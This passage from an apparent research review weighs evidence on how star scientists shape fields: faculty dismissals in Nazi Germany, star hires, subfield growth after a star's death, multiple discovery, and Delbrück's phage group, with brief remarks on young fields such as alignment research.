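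Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to their top-journal papers from 1925 to 1932, divided by eight to give a yearly figure. A professor with two such papers, cited 10 and 6 times, would score 2. The quality of a department was the average score of its professors. By this measure the dismissed mathematicians averaged 3.7 and those who stayed 0.9. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin 5 of 13, and the quality of both fell sharply. At a few universities the average rose, because the people they lost had scored below it. Waldinger used these changes to estimate what a better faculty does for its students:

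| Outcome | All students | Effect of a faculty one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is very large, at a little more than half of the average in the middle column. Established mathematicians could lose their most eminent colleagues without publishing less, probably because they already knew how to choose a problem and recognise a good result. Students were still learning these skills, and they also needed contacts and a recommendation from an influential supervisor.

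Some of the effect could come from recruitment. German students changed university about once on average, so the best students may have avoided departments that had lost their leading professors. Leaving out Jewish students, whom the regime was also driving away, did not change the results. The data cover only people who completed a doctorate, so they would miss any student who gave up after losing a supervisor. Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole faculty, so the estimates do not isolate one star's effect on their own students.

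### When a star arrives

A department that hires a star should gain what the German departments lost. Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Why Stars Matter*, a 2014 working paper covering 255 evolutionary biology departments between 1980 and 2008. Of these, 178 hired at least one star, defined as a scientist in the top 10% by citation-weighted papers to date. After the first star arrived, a department's output rose by 54%, or by 48% excluding the star's own papers. Part of the increase came from having more staff, but output per scientist also rose, by 26%.

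They then separated the incumbents, who were there before the star, from the recruits, who came later. They counted a person as related to the star if that person had cited the star's work before the move.

| | Related to the star | Unrelated | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of incumbents | +49% | Slight fall, not significant | No change |
| Quality of recruits | +434% | +48% | +68% |

Only 9% of incumbents were related to the star, so if all incumbents had started out equally productive, a fall of about 5% among the unrelated ones would cancel the related ones' gain.

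Recruits' quality is measured by the citation-weighted papers they had published before they arrived. The star's help at the new department cannot have raised it, so it is a fairly clean measure of recruitment. The 434% increase for related recruits looks more dramatic than it is because they started from a low base. Their average rose by 9.6 citation-weighted papers, compared with 8 for unrelated recruits.

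The incumbents' gain was also temporary. It peaked four years after the star arrived and came entirely from joint papers with the star. Working with the star explained much less of the improvement in recruits. The department's total output was still higher after eight years, when the data end.

Agrawal and colleagues use a model to explain why a star attracts better people in other areas too. In the model, a department has a fixed number of posts and always hires the best applicants. For example, a department with four posts and two research areas might have applicants of quality 9, 8, 7 and so on in each area. It hires the best two from each, with an average quality of 8.5. A star then joins the first area, which raises the quality of applicants by 3 there and by 1 in the second area. Their qualities are now 12, 11, 10 and 9 in the first area and 10, 9 and 8 in the second. The best four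 are 12, 11, 10 and 10, so three posts go to the star's area and one goes to the applicant of quality 10 in the other.

The average recruit in the second area has improved from 8.5 to 10. One point of that comes from the star attracting better applicants, and half a point comes from the department hiring only the best one. But the second area now gets one new colleague instead of two, which could explain why the incumbents there gained nothing.

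All of this assumes that the star caused the improvement. Stars choose where to go, and may prefer departments that are already improving. A department that has just received a large gift may also hire a star and several good younger people with the same money. Agrawal and colleagues made three checks:

- **Earlier trends.** Output had been flat for years before the star came. The quality of recruits began to rise a year after the arrival, and output without the star's papers after two years.
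- **Other departments.** If the whole university had become richer, its other departments should have grown or hired stars too. Allowing for changes in developmental biology, mathematics and psychology reduced the estimates only slightly.
- **Chance opportunities to hire.** Scientists often move between the sixth and ninth years of their careers, and often to places where they have old coauthors. A department therefore has a better chance of hiring a star when several stars who worked with its members early on reach that stage. This timing should have nothing to do with the department's plans. Using it to predict arrivals, they report, left the main results intact.

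The hardest explanation to rule out is a new plan to expand evolutionary biology alone, which would not show up in earlier years or in the psychology department. The third check is meant to address this, but old ties to rising scientists might also bring in good recruits by other routes. In the published version, *How stars matter*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) are still cautious about reading the results as causal. Using 140 departments in the United States and Canada, they estimate a 46% rise in output per scientist, well above the earlier 26%. Their estimate of the improvement in recruits changed less, from 68% to 64%.

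The effects of losing a star and gaining one on recruitment do not fully match. In the working paper, Agrawal and colleagues found that output fell when a star left, but the quality of recruits did not fall significantly. They suggest that a star's earlier recruits may keep attracting good people. In Germany, recruitment did suffer for decades, most likely because the Nazi government often removed several leading scientists from a department at once, leaving few to attract anyone.

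### Few institutions and no tenure

In these studies, much of a star's lasting effect on an institution comes from the people the institution later hires and the students it trains. How much the whole field gains depends on where the recruits would have gone otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues think their results look more like a redistribution of talent among departments than a gain for the field, because when one department recruits better scientists, other departments lose them. Evolutionary biology had well over a hundred departments, and a good biologist whom one failed to attract would usually have worked at another.

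Recruitment by stars could add more to the growth of a young field with few institutions than to that of an established one, because someone who doesn't join one of those institutions may never enter the field. If a star in alignment research attracts a physicist, alignment research gains a researcher, although physics loses one. None of these studies measured the effect in small fields, however. When only a few people in a field can supervise students, losing one of them also removes a large part of the field's capacity to train. By contrast, a German mathematics student in 1933 could in principle have moved to any of 33 departments, several of which had lost nobody.

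Tenure probably helped prolong the German losses. Full professors were civil servants, so a university that filled a chair badly might have to wait decades to fill it again. Companies and non-profits, where much alignment research takes place, can replace a weak hire much sooner. But their good people can also leave sooner, and a team may follow its star to another employer within months. The old employer might then lose almost everything, while the field loses little if the team continues the same work.

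## Whether stars keep newcomers out

A star who draws recruits to one department may discourage people elsewhere from working on the same problems. Max Planck, the physicist who founded quantum theory, thought that established scientists could delay new ideas for a generation, a view often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time". He wrote that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they die and younger scientists have grown up with it.

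Tests have given little support to the common reading of Planck, that older scientists are slower to accept new theories. Hull, Tessner and Diamond found in 1978 that age made only a minor difference to how readily scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) suggests that they did so because their secure jobs made it safer to hold unorthodox views.

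Sobchuk and Beheim also tested the idea on novelists, using 23,162 books by 6,177 authors from 1850 to 1940. The topics of fiction changed more because authors entered and left the field than because individual authors changed their subjects, and arrivals mattered almost twice as much as departures. If scientific fields also change mainly through the people who enter them, a star whose presence keeps outsiders away could slow a field down without ever rejecting a good theory.

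### Gatekeeping and deterrence

Stars could keep outsiders away by gatekeeping or by deterrence. Gatekeeping means someone who controls money, journals or posts denies them to outsiders. Deterrence means outsiders stay away on their own, for example because they expect a cool reception. New rules for grant panels might end gatekeeping but would do little about deterrence.

The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, is an unusually clear case of gatekeeping. Until the winter of 2025–26, a first-time author in most subjects needed only an institutional e-mail address. After a surge of poor submissions, arXiv began to require many newcomers to have an established author vouch for them. Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, estimates that this reduced the number of new authors by about 13%. The estimated drop was nearly half in subjects where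 people have few coauthors, such as economics, but very small in physics. A comparison with a similar website for biology suggests that many of the missing authors posted their work elsewhere.

Deterrence is harder to observe because no one is rejected. Suppose an outsider has an idea that would bring 10 units of recognition if the field accepted it, and developing it would take effort the outsider values at 4 units. With a 50% chance of acceptance, the expected gain is 5 − 4 = 1, so the project is worth starting. If the chance is only 30% because the field's leading figure favours another approach, the expected gain is 3 − 4 = −1. The outsider works on something else, and the star may never learn of the idea.

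### What happens to a subfield when its star dies

If stars keep people out by either route, more outsiders should enter a field after its star dies. The 2010 study of bereaved coauthors could not detect this because it followed only people who had worked with the star. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed everyone who published on the star's topics.

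They started from 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen by much the same criteria as in the 2010 study. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. About 41% of the deaths were sudden, and most of the others followed a long illness.

Azoulay and colleagues next defined the subfields without relying on citations or collaborations, since both might change after the star's death. They took every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, which in the life sciences usually means the head of the laboratory. They then found similar papers using the "related articles" function of PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, which compares subject terms and the words of titles and abstracts. Each of the star's papers, together with its related articles, counted as one subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz,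 who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. One of them, built around a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related articles.

This gave 3,076 subfields for the dead stars. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built another 31,142 around papers by stars who were still alive. Each comparison paper appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and came from a star of similar age. The two groups of subfields developed in parallel before the deaths, although the matching did not require this.

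| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's past collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| Total | +5.2% (imprecise) |

The total number of papers could rise because collaborators had written only about 11% of them. Of every 100 papers, their 11 would become about 9, while the other 89 would become about 97. But the margin of error for the change in the total includes zero, and these figures leave out the star's own papers, which the subfield also lost. When Azoulay and colleagues included the star's papers in their 2015 draft, they found a total rise of only about 2%, and that estimate was also imprecise. The safest conclusion is that subfields stayed roughly the same size while the people in them changed.

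Press reports of the draft give a larger fall for collaborators, about 40%. The draft counted the star as a collaborator, so part of that fall was the end of the star's own publications. Excluding those publications, the draft's figure was 20%, almost the same as in the published version.

The percentages are averages over all the years after the death. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) describes them as annual rates, but growth of 8.6% a year would have raised other people's output by half within five years. Their output actually rose more slowly, though the increase kept growing and showed no sign of being temporary.

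Sudden deaths are better evidence than expected ones, because a star who expects to die has time to arrange a succession. In the draft, the overall growth appeared mostly after expected deaths, which is a reason for caution. But highly cited papers by non-collaborators increased about equally after both kinds of death, and Azoulay and colleagues report in the published version that their main results hold for each kind separately.

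### Who came in, and with what

The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's competitors to take over, and were surprised that they did not. The newcomers were mostly established scientists from other areas. According to the draft, they were no younger than usual, though they were less likely to belong to the scientific elite. Planck's idea that a younger generation takes over therefore explains little of the growth.

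Their papers were also unusually successful. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its citations among all biomedical papers of the same year:

| Citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not significant) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
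| Top 1% | +38% |

Citations may overstate the improvement. A star's new papers would have attracted many of the citations on their topic, and when the star stops publishing, some of those citations must go to other authors. A paper of the same quality could then rank higher than before. This probably explains some of the 38%, but nobody knows how much.

The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics and brought in ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least one of its papers did not rise. The newcomers also relied less on the star's work, though they still used it. The number of papers that did not cite the star rose by 16%, compared with 8% for papers that did.

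### How stars might keep people out

Few of the stars could have used formal positions to keep outsiders away. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels, and another three edited journals. Leaving out these six hardly changed the results.

Azoulay and colleagues therefore looked for deterrence by comparing different kinds of subfield. The table shows the change in papers by non-collaborators after a star's death. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant. The last three rows cover only the subfields of the more highly cited stars, where most of the entry took place.

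| Characteristic of the star or subfield | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Star's citations | +4% (n.s.) | +13% |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% (n.s.) | +18% |
| Star's share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% (n.s.) |
| How often its authors form closed circles of coauthors | +14% | +7% (n.s.) |
| Number of the star's collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% (n.s.) |

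More outsiders entered after the death of a very eminent star than after that of a lesser one. Deterrence predicts this, since an outsider has more to fear from a famous opponent. But the margins of error for high and low eminence overlap considerably, and they overlap least when eminence is measured by funding. The funding result also has another possible explanation, because a well-funded star's death leaves money for others. After a death, the number of NIH grants behind non-collaborators' papers in the subfield rose by about 12%, while the number behind collaborators' papers fell. However, easier access to money should have helped the star's existing competitors at least as much as outsiders, yet mostly outsiders came in.

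Tight-knit subfields, whose papers resemble one another or whose authors often work together, seem to have admitted fewer newcomers than looser ones, even after the star had gone. The differences are not statistically significant, but they go in the same direction on all three measures that Azoulay and colleagues tried. (The table leaves out the third, how often the subfield's papers cite each other.) Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, suggest a reason. As scientists come to share problems and methods, they start to expect newcomers to share them too. An outsider would then face resistance from the whole community, which can continue after its leader has gone.

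A close community can be easy for its own students to enter and hard for everyone else. This may explain why the result on tight-knit subfields seems to contradict Wang, who found that subjects with many coauthorship ties lost the fewest newcomers. Many first-time authors on arXiv presumably belong to a group whose senior members can vouch for them, while scientists who move in from another area have no such connections.

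Gatekeeping by the star's collaborators may also play a part. Where unusually many of them had sat on NIH panels, the usual influx of outsiders did not occur. Fewer than a tenth of the subfields compared were of this kind, so the estimate is very imprecise. Other research makes gatekeeping more plausible for grants than for journals. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers were not much harder on novel papers and that editors tended to prefer them. It also cites several studies in which funding competitions selected against novelty.

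All these comparisons are correlations, because even though the timing of a death may be close to random, the kind of subfield a star works in is not. Azoulay and colleagues also never asked the newcomers why they came. As Undark points out, some may not have known that the star had died, and journal editors short of papers from the star's circle may have accepted more from outsiders. The philosopher of science Kevin Zollman told Undark that scientists usually have more ideas than time, so they may drop one that looks likely to start a fight. The case for deterrence therefore rests mostly on the lack of a better explanation and on entry having been greatest after the most eminent stars died.

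### Whether stars hold science back

Many readers have drawn a stronger conclusion. Resnick (2015) covered the draft for Vox in *Study: Elite scientists can hold back science*. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, applied the idea to research on extending human life. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) calls the study empirical confirmation of Planck's claim. Sobchuk and Beheim also count the study as support for Planck, but they wrongly say the subfields collapsed.

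Azoulay and colleagues encouraged this reading at first. In the abstract of their working paper (2015), they concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", but the published abstract omits that sentence. Graff Zivin told Inverse, "We are NOT saying that stars are bad for science." Azoulay made the same point to Dizikes (2019), in *Deaths of prominent life scientists tend to be followed by a surge*, but added that stars may "overstay their welcome" and dismiss foreign ideas for too long. He also told Inside Higher Ed that funders and publishers should create more ways in for newcomers. So they don't think science would be better off without stars, but they suspect that stars stay influential for too long.

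Their results do not show that science as a whole gained from the deaths. The newcomers' total output did not increase, so their extra papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written on other subjects. The draft had found no such displacement, so this result may depend on the method used. To judge whether science gained, one would have to compare the value of the new papers with the value of both the work the newcomers gave up and the work the star and the collaborators would have done. Azoulay and colleagues did not attempt this comparison and declined to draw policy conclusions.

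Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers' papers were not especially disruptive, as measured by what later papers cite. A new paper displaces the work it built on if later papers cite it without citing that work, and adds to the work if they cite both. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay told the American Economic Association. Planck was thinking of revolutions such as quantum theory, whereas the study covers ordinary research within settled theories.

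The influx was also largest after the deaths of stars whose subfields had been losing momentum. Old age alone does not explain this, because most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the effect was small for the oldest. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of deep learning, similarly attributes resistance to new ideas more to established researchers' position than to their age. Like the studies of bereaved coauthors, the study of these influxes cannot show what a subfield would have been if the star had never worked in it.

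### What would have to be true of a young field

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to other kinds of research, such as mathematics (where people work alone or in very small groups), physics that depends on expensive machines, and research in companies. Young fields also differ from biomedicine in other ways. Arguing from this study that a young field's stars are holding it back requires all of the following premises.

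1. **Capable outsiders are ready to enter.** American medical schools employ more than 200,000 faculty members, and many of them could write a paper in a neighbouring subfield with the laboratory and skills they already have. A young field may have few neighbours of this kind. If it also offers few jobs and little training, outsiders may stay away for those reasons, whatever its stars do.

2. **The stars put off more people than they attract.** Biomedical scientists can find a subfield through its journals and learn its methods from many people. In a young field, which may rely on its stars for recruiting and teaching, losing one would remove the attraction along with any deterrent.

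3. **One person's approach dominates.** Where researchers disagree about which problems matter, an outsider who dislikes one leader's approach can join another group or start a new one. The premise is more plausible for a young field with a single leader, particularly if that person also advises its only large funder. In that case, the results for loosely connected subfields suggest that outsiders might enter quickly once the leader had gone.

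4. **What newcomers bring is worth more than what it replaces.** Citations are at least a rough guide to value in biomedicine, but perhaps not in a young field, which lacks agreed standards. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping could even help a field at its beginning, by letting people build on shared assumptions and methods. On the other hand, newcomers who leave less important work could do more good in the young field even if they publish no more than before.

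5. **The field can spare the star's circle.** In the biomedical subfields, past collaborators wrote 11% of the papers, so other people could easily make up for their decline. In a young field, nearly everyone may have worked with the star. If the percentages from biomedicine applied, total output would rise only where collaborators wrote less than about 29% of the papers. Where they wrote half, it would fall by about 6%, even before subtracting the star's own papers.

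## Whether someone else would have made the discovery

Studies of star researchers' deaths and departures count the papers other people write afterward, but don't measure whether those papers contain the discoveries the star would have made. To judge how replaceable a star is, researchers would need to estimate how much later someone else would have made each discovery. A discovery is highly replaceable if others would have made it soon after.

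Citations and fame do not measure how long someone else would have taken to make the discovery. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office in February 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray, who had also designed a telephone, and few people today have heard of Gray. Credit in science is split more evenly. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races in structural biology, in which rival teams had worked out the shape of the same protein before either published. The losing paper received 44% of the pair's citations. The winner got its larger share for being first, usually by a matter of months. Reputation also affected the split, as the Matthew effect predicts. Well-known laboratories that beat obscure ones got 65% of the citations, while obscure laboratories that beat well-known ones got 46%.

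### The argument from multiple discovery

A multiple is a discovery that two or more people made independently, and a singleton is a discovery that only one person made. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 multiples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that an invention no longer depends on any one inventor once its ingredients exist. They named six men who claimed to have put electric motors on railways, then asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

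In 1961 Merton went further and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. On this view, most singletons would have become multiples if other people had not stopped working on the problem once someone published. One of his examples was the physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished, so nobody gave up on a problem because he had solved it. Other people did make the same discoveries later, but the wait could be long. Cavendish found what is now called Ohm's law more than forty years before Georg Ohm published it.

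Merton also argued that scientists would not worry so much about being beaten to a discovery if they had no rivals. Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, but Hill and Stein's survey of 822 structural biologists weakens it. The biologists put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27% on average, when the true figure was about 3%.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argued that geniuses are not dispensable, even if someone else would have made each of their discoveries. He described a genius as the equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists of varying degrees of talent". If a scientist makes twenty discoveries, each of which a different person would have made a few years later, it would have taken twenty people to replace that scientist. Those people are now free to work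 on something else.

Merton's evidence was that undeniable geniuses had made many discoveries that others also made independently. This supports his view of those discoveries, but is little evidence about the rest of their work. He also warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but seldom how many others tried and failed. A funder who supports only one team to avoid duplication may therefore delay the discovery, perhaps by a generation. Repeating a discovery is also useful because scientists overlook many new results and are more likely to notice one that several people report.

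### Problems with counting multiples

Ogburn and Thomas looked for multiples, so their list cannot show what share of inventions had several inventors. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started instead from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which was not compiled to find multiples. Of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, 105 had some parallel effort, counting descriptions of designs that could plausibly have worked. In 72 cases, at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writes that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's count supports a weaker claim, since about 45% of the inventions had no known parallel effort.

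It can also be hard to tell whether two efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock and Charles Goodyear both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Automated methods have a related problem. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) uses citation patterns to find papers that share a breakthrough. Its definition covers independent discoveries, but also cases where the same authors spread one finding over several papers. It found both kinds among ten landmark papers it examined, so a simple count of shared breakthroughs would overstate how often different scientists make the same discovery.

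Independent discoveries of the same result may differ in content. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) concludes from millions of papers that breakthroughs come in multiples. It treats papers as versions of the same breakthrough if each displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. By this measure, the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made one breakthrough in the 1930s, because both displaced a paper by Kurt Gödel. Both showed that some mathematical questions cannot be settled by any mechanical procedure. Church used a notation for functions, while Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and this machine became the standard model of a computer. If Turing had never worked on the problem, mathematicians would still have had the theorem from Church, but they might not have had Turing's model.

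Li and colleagues accept that Church's framework could have dominated instead of Turing's, but argue that science would still have advanced. That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that someone else would have made the same discovery.

### A simple model of the wait

A small model shows how the wait depends on the number of people who could make a discovery. It is only an illustration. Suppose that *N* people could each make it, that they work independently, and that each has the same constant chance of success, at a rate of *r* per year. The expected wait is then 1/(*Nr*). Without one of them it is 1/((*N* − 1)*r*), so the expected delay from losing one person is

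1/((*N* − 1)*r*) − 1/(*Nr*) = 1/(*N*(*N* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.1, a person working alone would need ten years on average, and the model gives:

| People who could make the discovery | Expected wait | Expected wait without one of them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 | 365 days | 406 days | 41 days |
| 30 | 122 days | 126 days | 4 days |

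With ten times as many people, the delay is almost 150 times shorter, because a larger field finds things sooner and any one member is less likely to be the person who finds them.

These delays are for losing a person picked in advance, who would often not have been first anyway. Without the person who actually made the discovery, the others would have needed another 1/((*N* − 1)*r*) on average, which is five years when *N* is 3 and about four months when *N* is 30. Delays also add up when discoveries build on each other. If ten such discoveries must be made in sequence, a group of three needs 33 years on average and a group of two needs 50. For groups of 30 and 29, the difference is about six weeks.

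Suppose one member is a star who works ten times as fast as the others, at a rate of 1 instead of 0.1. In the model this person is worth exactly ten ordinary colleagues, much like Merton's genius. Losing the star delays the discovery by 4.2 years if there are two colleagues, but by only 32 days if there are 29. Losing one member of a group of three ordinary researchers delays it by 1.7 years, so that loss matters more than losing the star of a group of thirty.

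The assumption of independence matters even more, because people who trained together may share the same mistake. Suppose the discoverer is absent and 29 others remain, but there is a one in five chance that all of them hold a false belief that would take ten years to correct. The average wait then rises from four months to two years and four months, and adding more people with the same training would hardly shorten it. The wait could also be shorter than the model predicts if outsiders had been avoiding the problem because of the star and some take it up once the star has gone.

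Li and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of the model. If the same number of people had pursued every discovery, independently and with the same chance of success, the number who reached each one would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large numbers are extremely rare. In four datasets, they found far more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce. They infer that rival efforts are not independent. But independent efforts would produce the same pattern if some problems attracted many more people than others. In either case, no single value of *N* can describe a whole field.

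### How often scientists have rivals

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often two people have the same idea at once. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

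Hill and Stein's data are better, because structural biologists must deposit their results in a shared database before they publish. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, 5% were in a race that both teams had nearly finished. Formal disputes over who had invented something first were far rarer in American patents, at about 0.02% of successful applications.

Michaël Bikard developed another method, which he describes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. It finds pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side, as if for the same discovery. It has produced 10,927 pairs in biomedicine, with measures of how similar the two papers are. Clancy points out that the method works only for papers with enough citations, so the number of pairs does not show how often two papers report the same discovery.

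Clancy considers 2% to 3% a plausible chance that someone else publishes a typical idea at about the same time, and uses this to estimate how long the idea would otherwise take to appear. If the chance is 3% each year, the probability that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, and at 2% it is 67%. Most ordinary papers would then have no replacement for at least 20 years.

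This result depends heavily on the assumption that the 2% to 3% risk covers a full year. Hill and Stein's figure of 3% covers only the time between submission and publication, usually about two to six months. If the risk is 3% every four months, the probability that nobody else finds the result within 20 years falls to 16%. However, their figure comes from structural biology, which probably has more rivals than most fields because everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved and each has one right answer. The evidence shows that most papers have no rival about to publish, but not how long it would take for one to appear.

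Important problems attract more rivals. Clancy reports that proteins solved by more than one team received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others, and that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If there is a 10% chance each year that a rival publishes an important idea, the chance that none does within 20 years is only 12%. Clancy therefore thinks the discoveries most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and still has many multiples. But he did not count them separately, and he calls this weak evidence.

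### Small fields and the choice of problems

A field should depend most on individuals when few people could do the work, and when the important step is choosing a problem that nobody else is considering. Young fields often meet both conditions. They have few researchers, and without an agreed list of problems, those researchers may not be competing to solve the same ones.

The argument about small fields rests mainly on arithmetic. The studies of rivals cover large, established fields, and none measured how long it takes someone to make a given discovery in a small one. The argument also depends on how many people are able and willing to work on a particular problem, not on the size of the field. That number can be three in a field of thousands, or larger than the field itself if outsiders are ready to join.

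The best evidence on the choice of problems comes from periods when scientists could not easily read each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) of the First World War, when the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers on the two sides became less alike with each year of the war. If existing knowledge alone determined what scientists study, the topics of two groups that started with the same knowledge should not have diverged so quickly, although different military needs may explain some of the divergence.

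During the Cold War, Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of mathematics in Moscow, where his student Vladimir Arnold opened a new branch of geometry. Borjas and Doran, whom Clancy quotes, say that American mathematicians did far less in these areas than one would expect from the size of their community. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

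Researchers working in isolation sometimes reached equivalent results. Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved Cook's theorem, a foundation of the theory of which problems computers can solve efficiently, and Leonid Levin independently found an equivalent result in Moscow. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) lists the theorem as a simultaneous discovery.

These comparisons make it plausible that one person's choice of problem can shape a field for decades. But they compare whole communities, and Kolmogorov's influence is hard to separate from that of the institutions around him. The evidence that individuals affect how a field frames its problems is even weaker, because it consists of single cases such as Turing's machine. Even in Turing's case, another logician, Emil Post, described a very similar machine in the same year.

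## What happened to young fields built by a few people

Young fields have too few people for the methods economists used on biomedicine, so the evidence consists mostly of histories of single fields. This evidence is weaker, but it covers things that citation data leave out, such as who chose the problem, who trained the students and whether anything stopped when a founder left.

### The phage group

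In the 1930s, only a handful of people studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and two of the best left no successors. In a memoir of the physicist Max Delbrück for the National Academy of Sciences (2024), William Hayes names them as Martin Schlesinger, who died in 1936, and Macfarlane Burnet, who soon changed fields. Delbrück learned about phages in the late 1930s from Emory Ellis at the California Institute of Technology. They worked together for a year before Ellis went back to studying tumours.

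Delbrück supplied the problem of how living things copy themselves. Phages seemed a very simple system for studying it, because a single phage enters a bacterium and about 200 come out half an hour later. He met Salvador Luria in 1940 and Alfred Hershey in 1943, and the three formed the core of the phage group, which helped found molecular biology.

Luria and Delbrück also supplied methods. Some bacteria survive phages and pass on their resistance, and Luria wanted to know whether contact with the phage caused the resistance or chance mutations had produced it earlier. He proposed growing many separate cultures and counting the survivors in each. The counts would differ only by sampling error if contact caused resistance, but would vary far more if mutations came first. A bacterium that mutates ten divisions before the count leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the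 last moment leaves one or two. Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks, and the experiments showed that mutations came first.

In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages and one strain of bacteria, so that laboratories could compare their results. From 1945 a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, near New York, taught phage methods to biologists, chemists and physicists. At least 30 of the roughly 130 students in the first ten courses became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though some might have done so without the course. The Rockefeller Foundation provided some of the money, paying half of Delbrück's salary at Vanderbilt University on condition that he had half his time free for biology.

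In *The development of a scientific specialty*, Mullins (1972) used the phage group to build a general model of how fields form. Harvey (2012) summarises the model in *Social Research Glossary*. At first, a few established scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing each other. They begin to correspond and write papers in twos and threes. A cluster then forms at one or a few institutions, normally with some graduate students and at least three researchers who have doctorates. Finally, the students succeed on their own and spread to other places, and the field acquires regular training and jobs. If the model is right, a field largely stops depending on its founders at this last step. Mullins thought that most groups never reach it, because they need a research programme, an organiser, a training centre and money. Harvey objects that only a few unsystematic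 examples support applying the model to other fields.

### Delbrück's second field

Around 1950 Delbrück became interested in how organisms sense their surroundings. He thought phage research was "in good hands", and the results of the next few years supported that view. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase showed that phages inject DNA into bacteria and leave most of their protein outside. A year later James Watson, who had been Luria's doctoral student, and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. The summer course ran until 1970.

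The phage group did very well without its founder's full attention. But Delbrück left because the field was doing well, and he stayed in touch with it, so his departure tested the field much less than his sudden death would have.

Delbrück then tried to build another field around *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. He again ran summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than 100 people over twelve years. But the group grew slowly, and nobody from the phage group switched to it. It made no major breakthrough in its central problem, though neither did people who studied the same problem in other organisms. The leader, the place and the style of organising were the same as before, and Delbrück was now famous. The biggest difference was probably the organism. A phage experiment could take half an hour, whereas crossing two strains of *Phycomyces* took months. Some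 of Delbrück's colleagues also thought he had neglected its genetics and biochemistry. A comparison of two fields proves little, but it suggests that a star who founds one successful field can't necessarily do it again with a less tractable problem.

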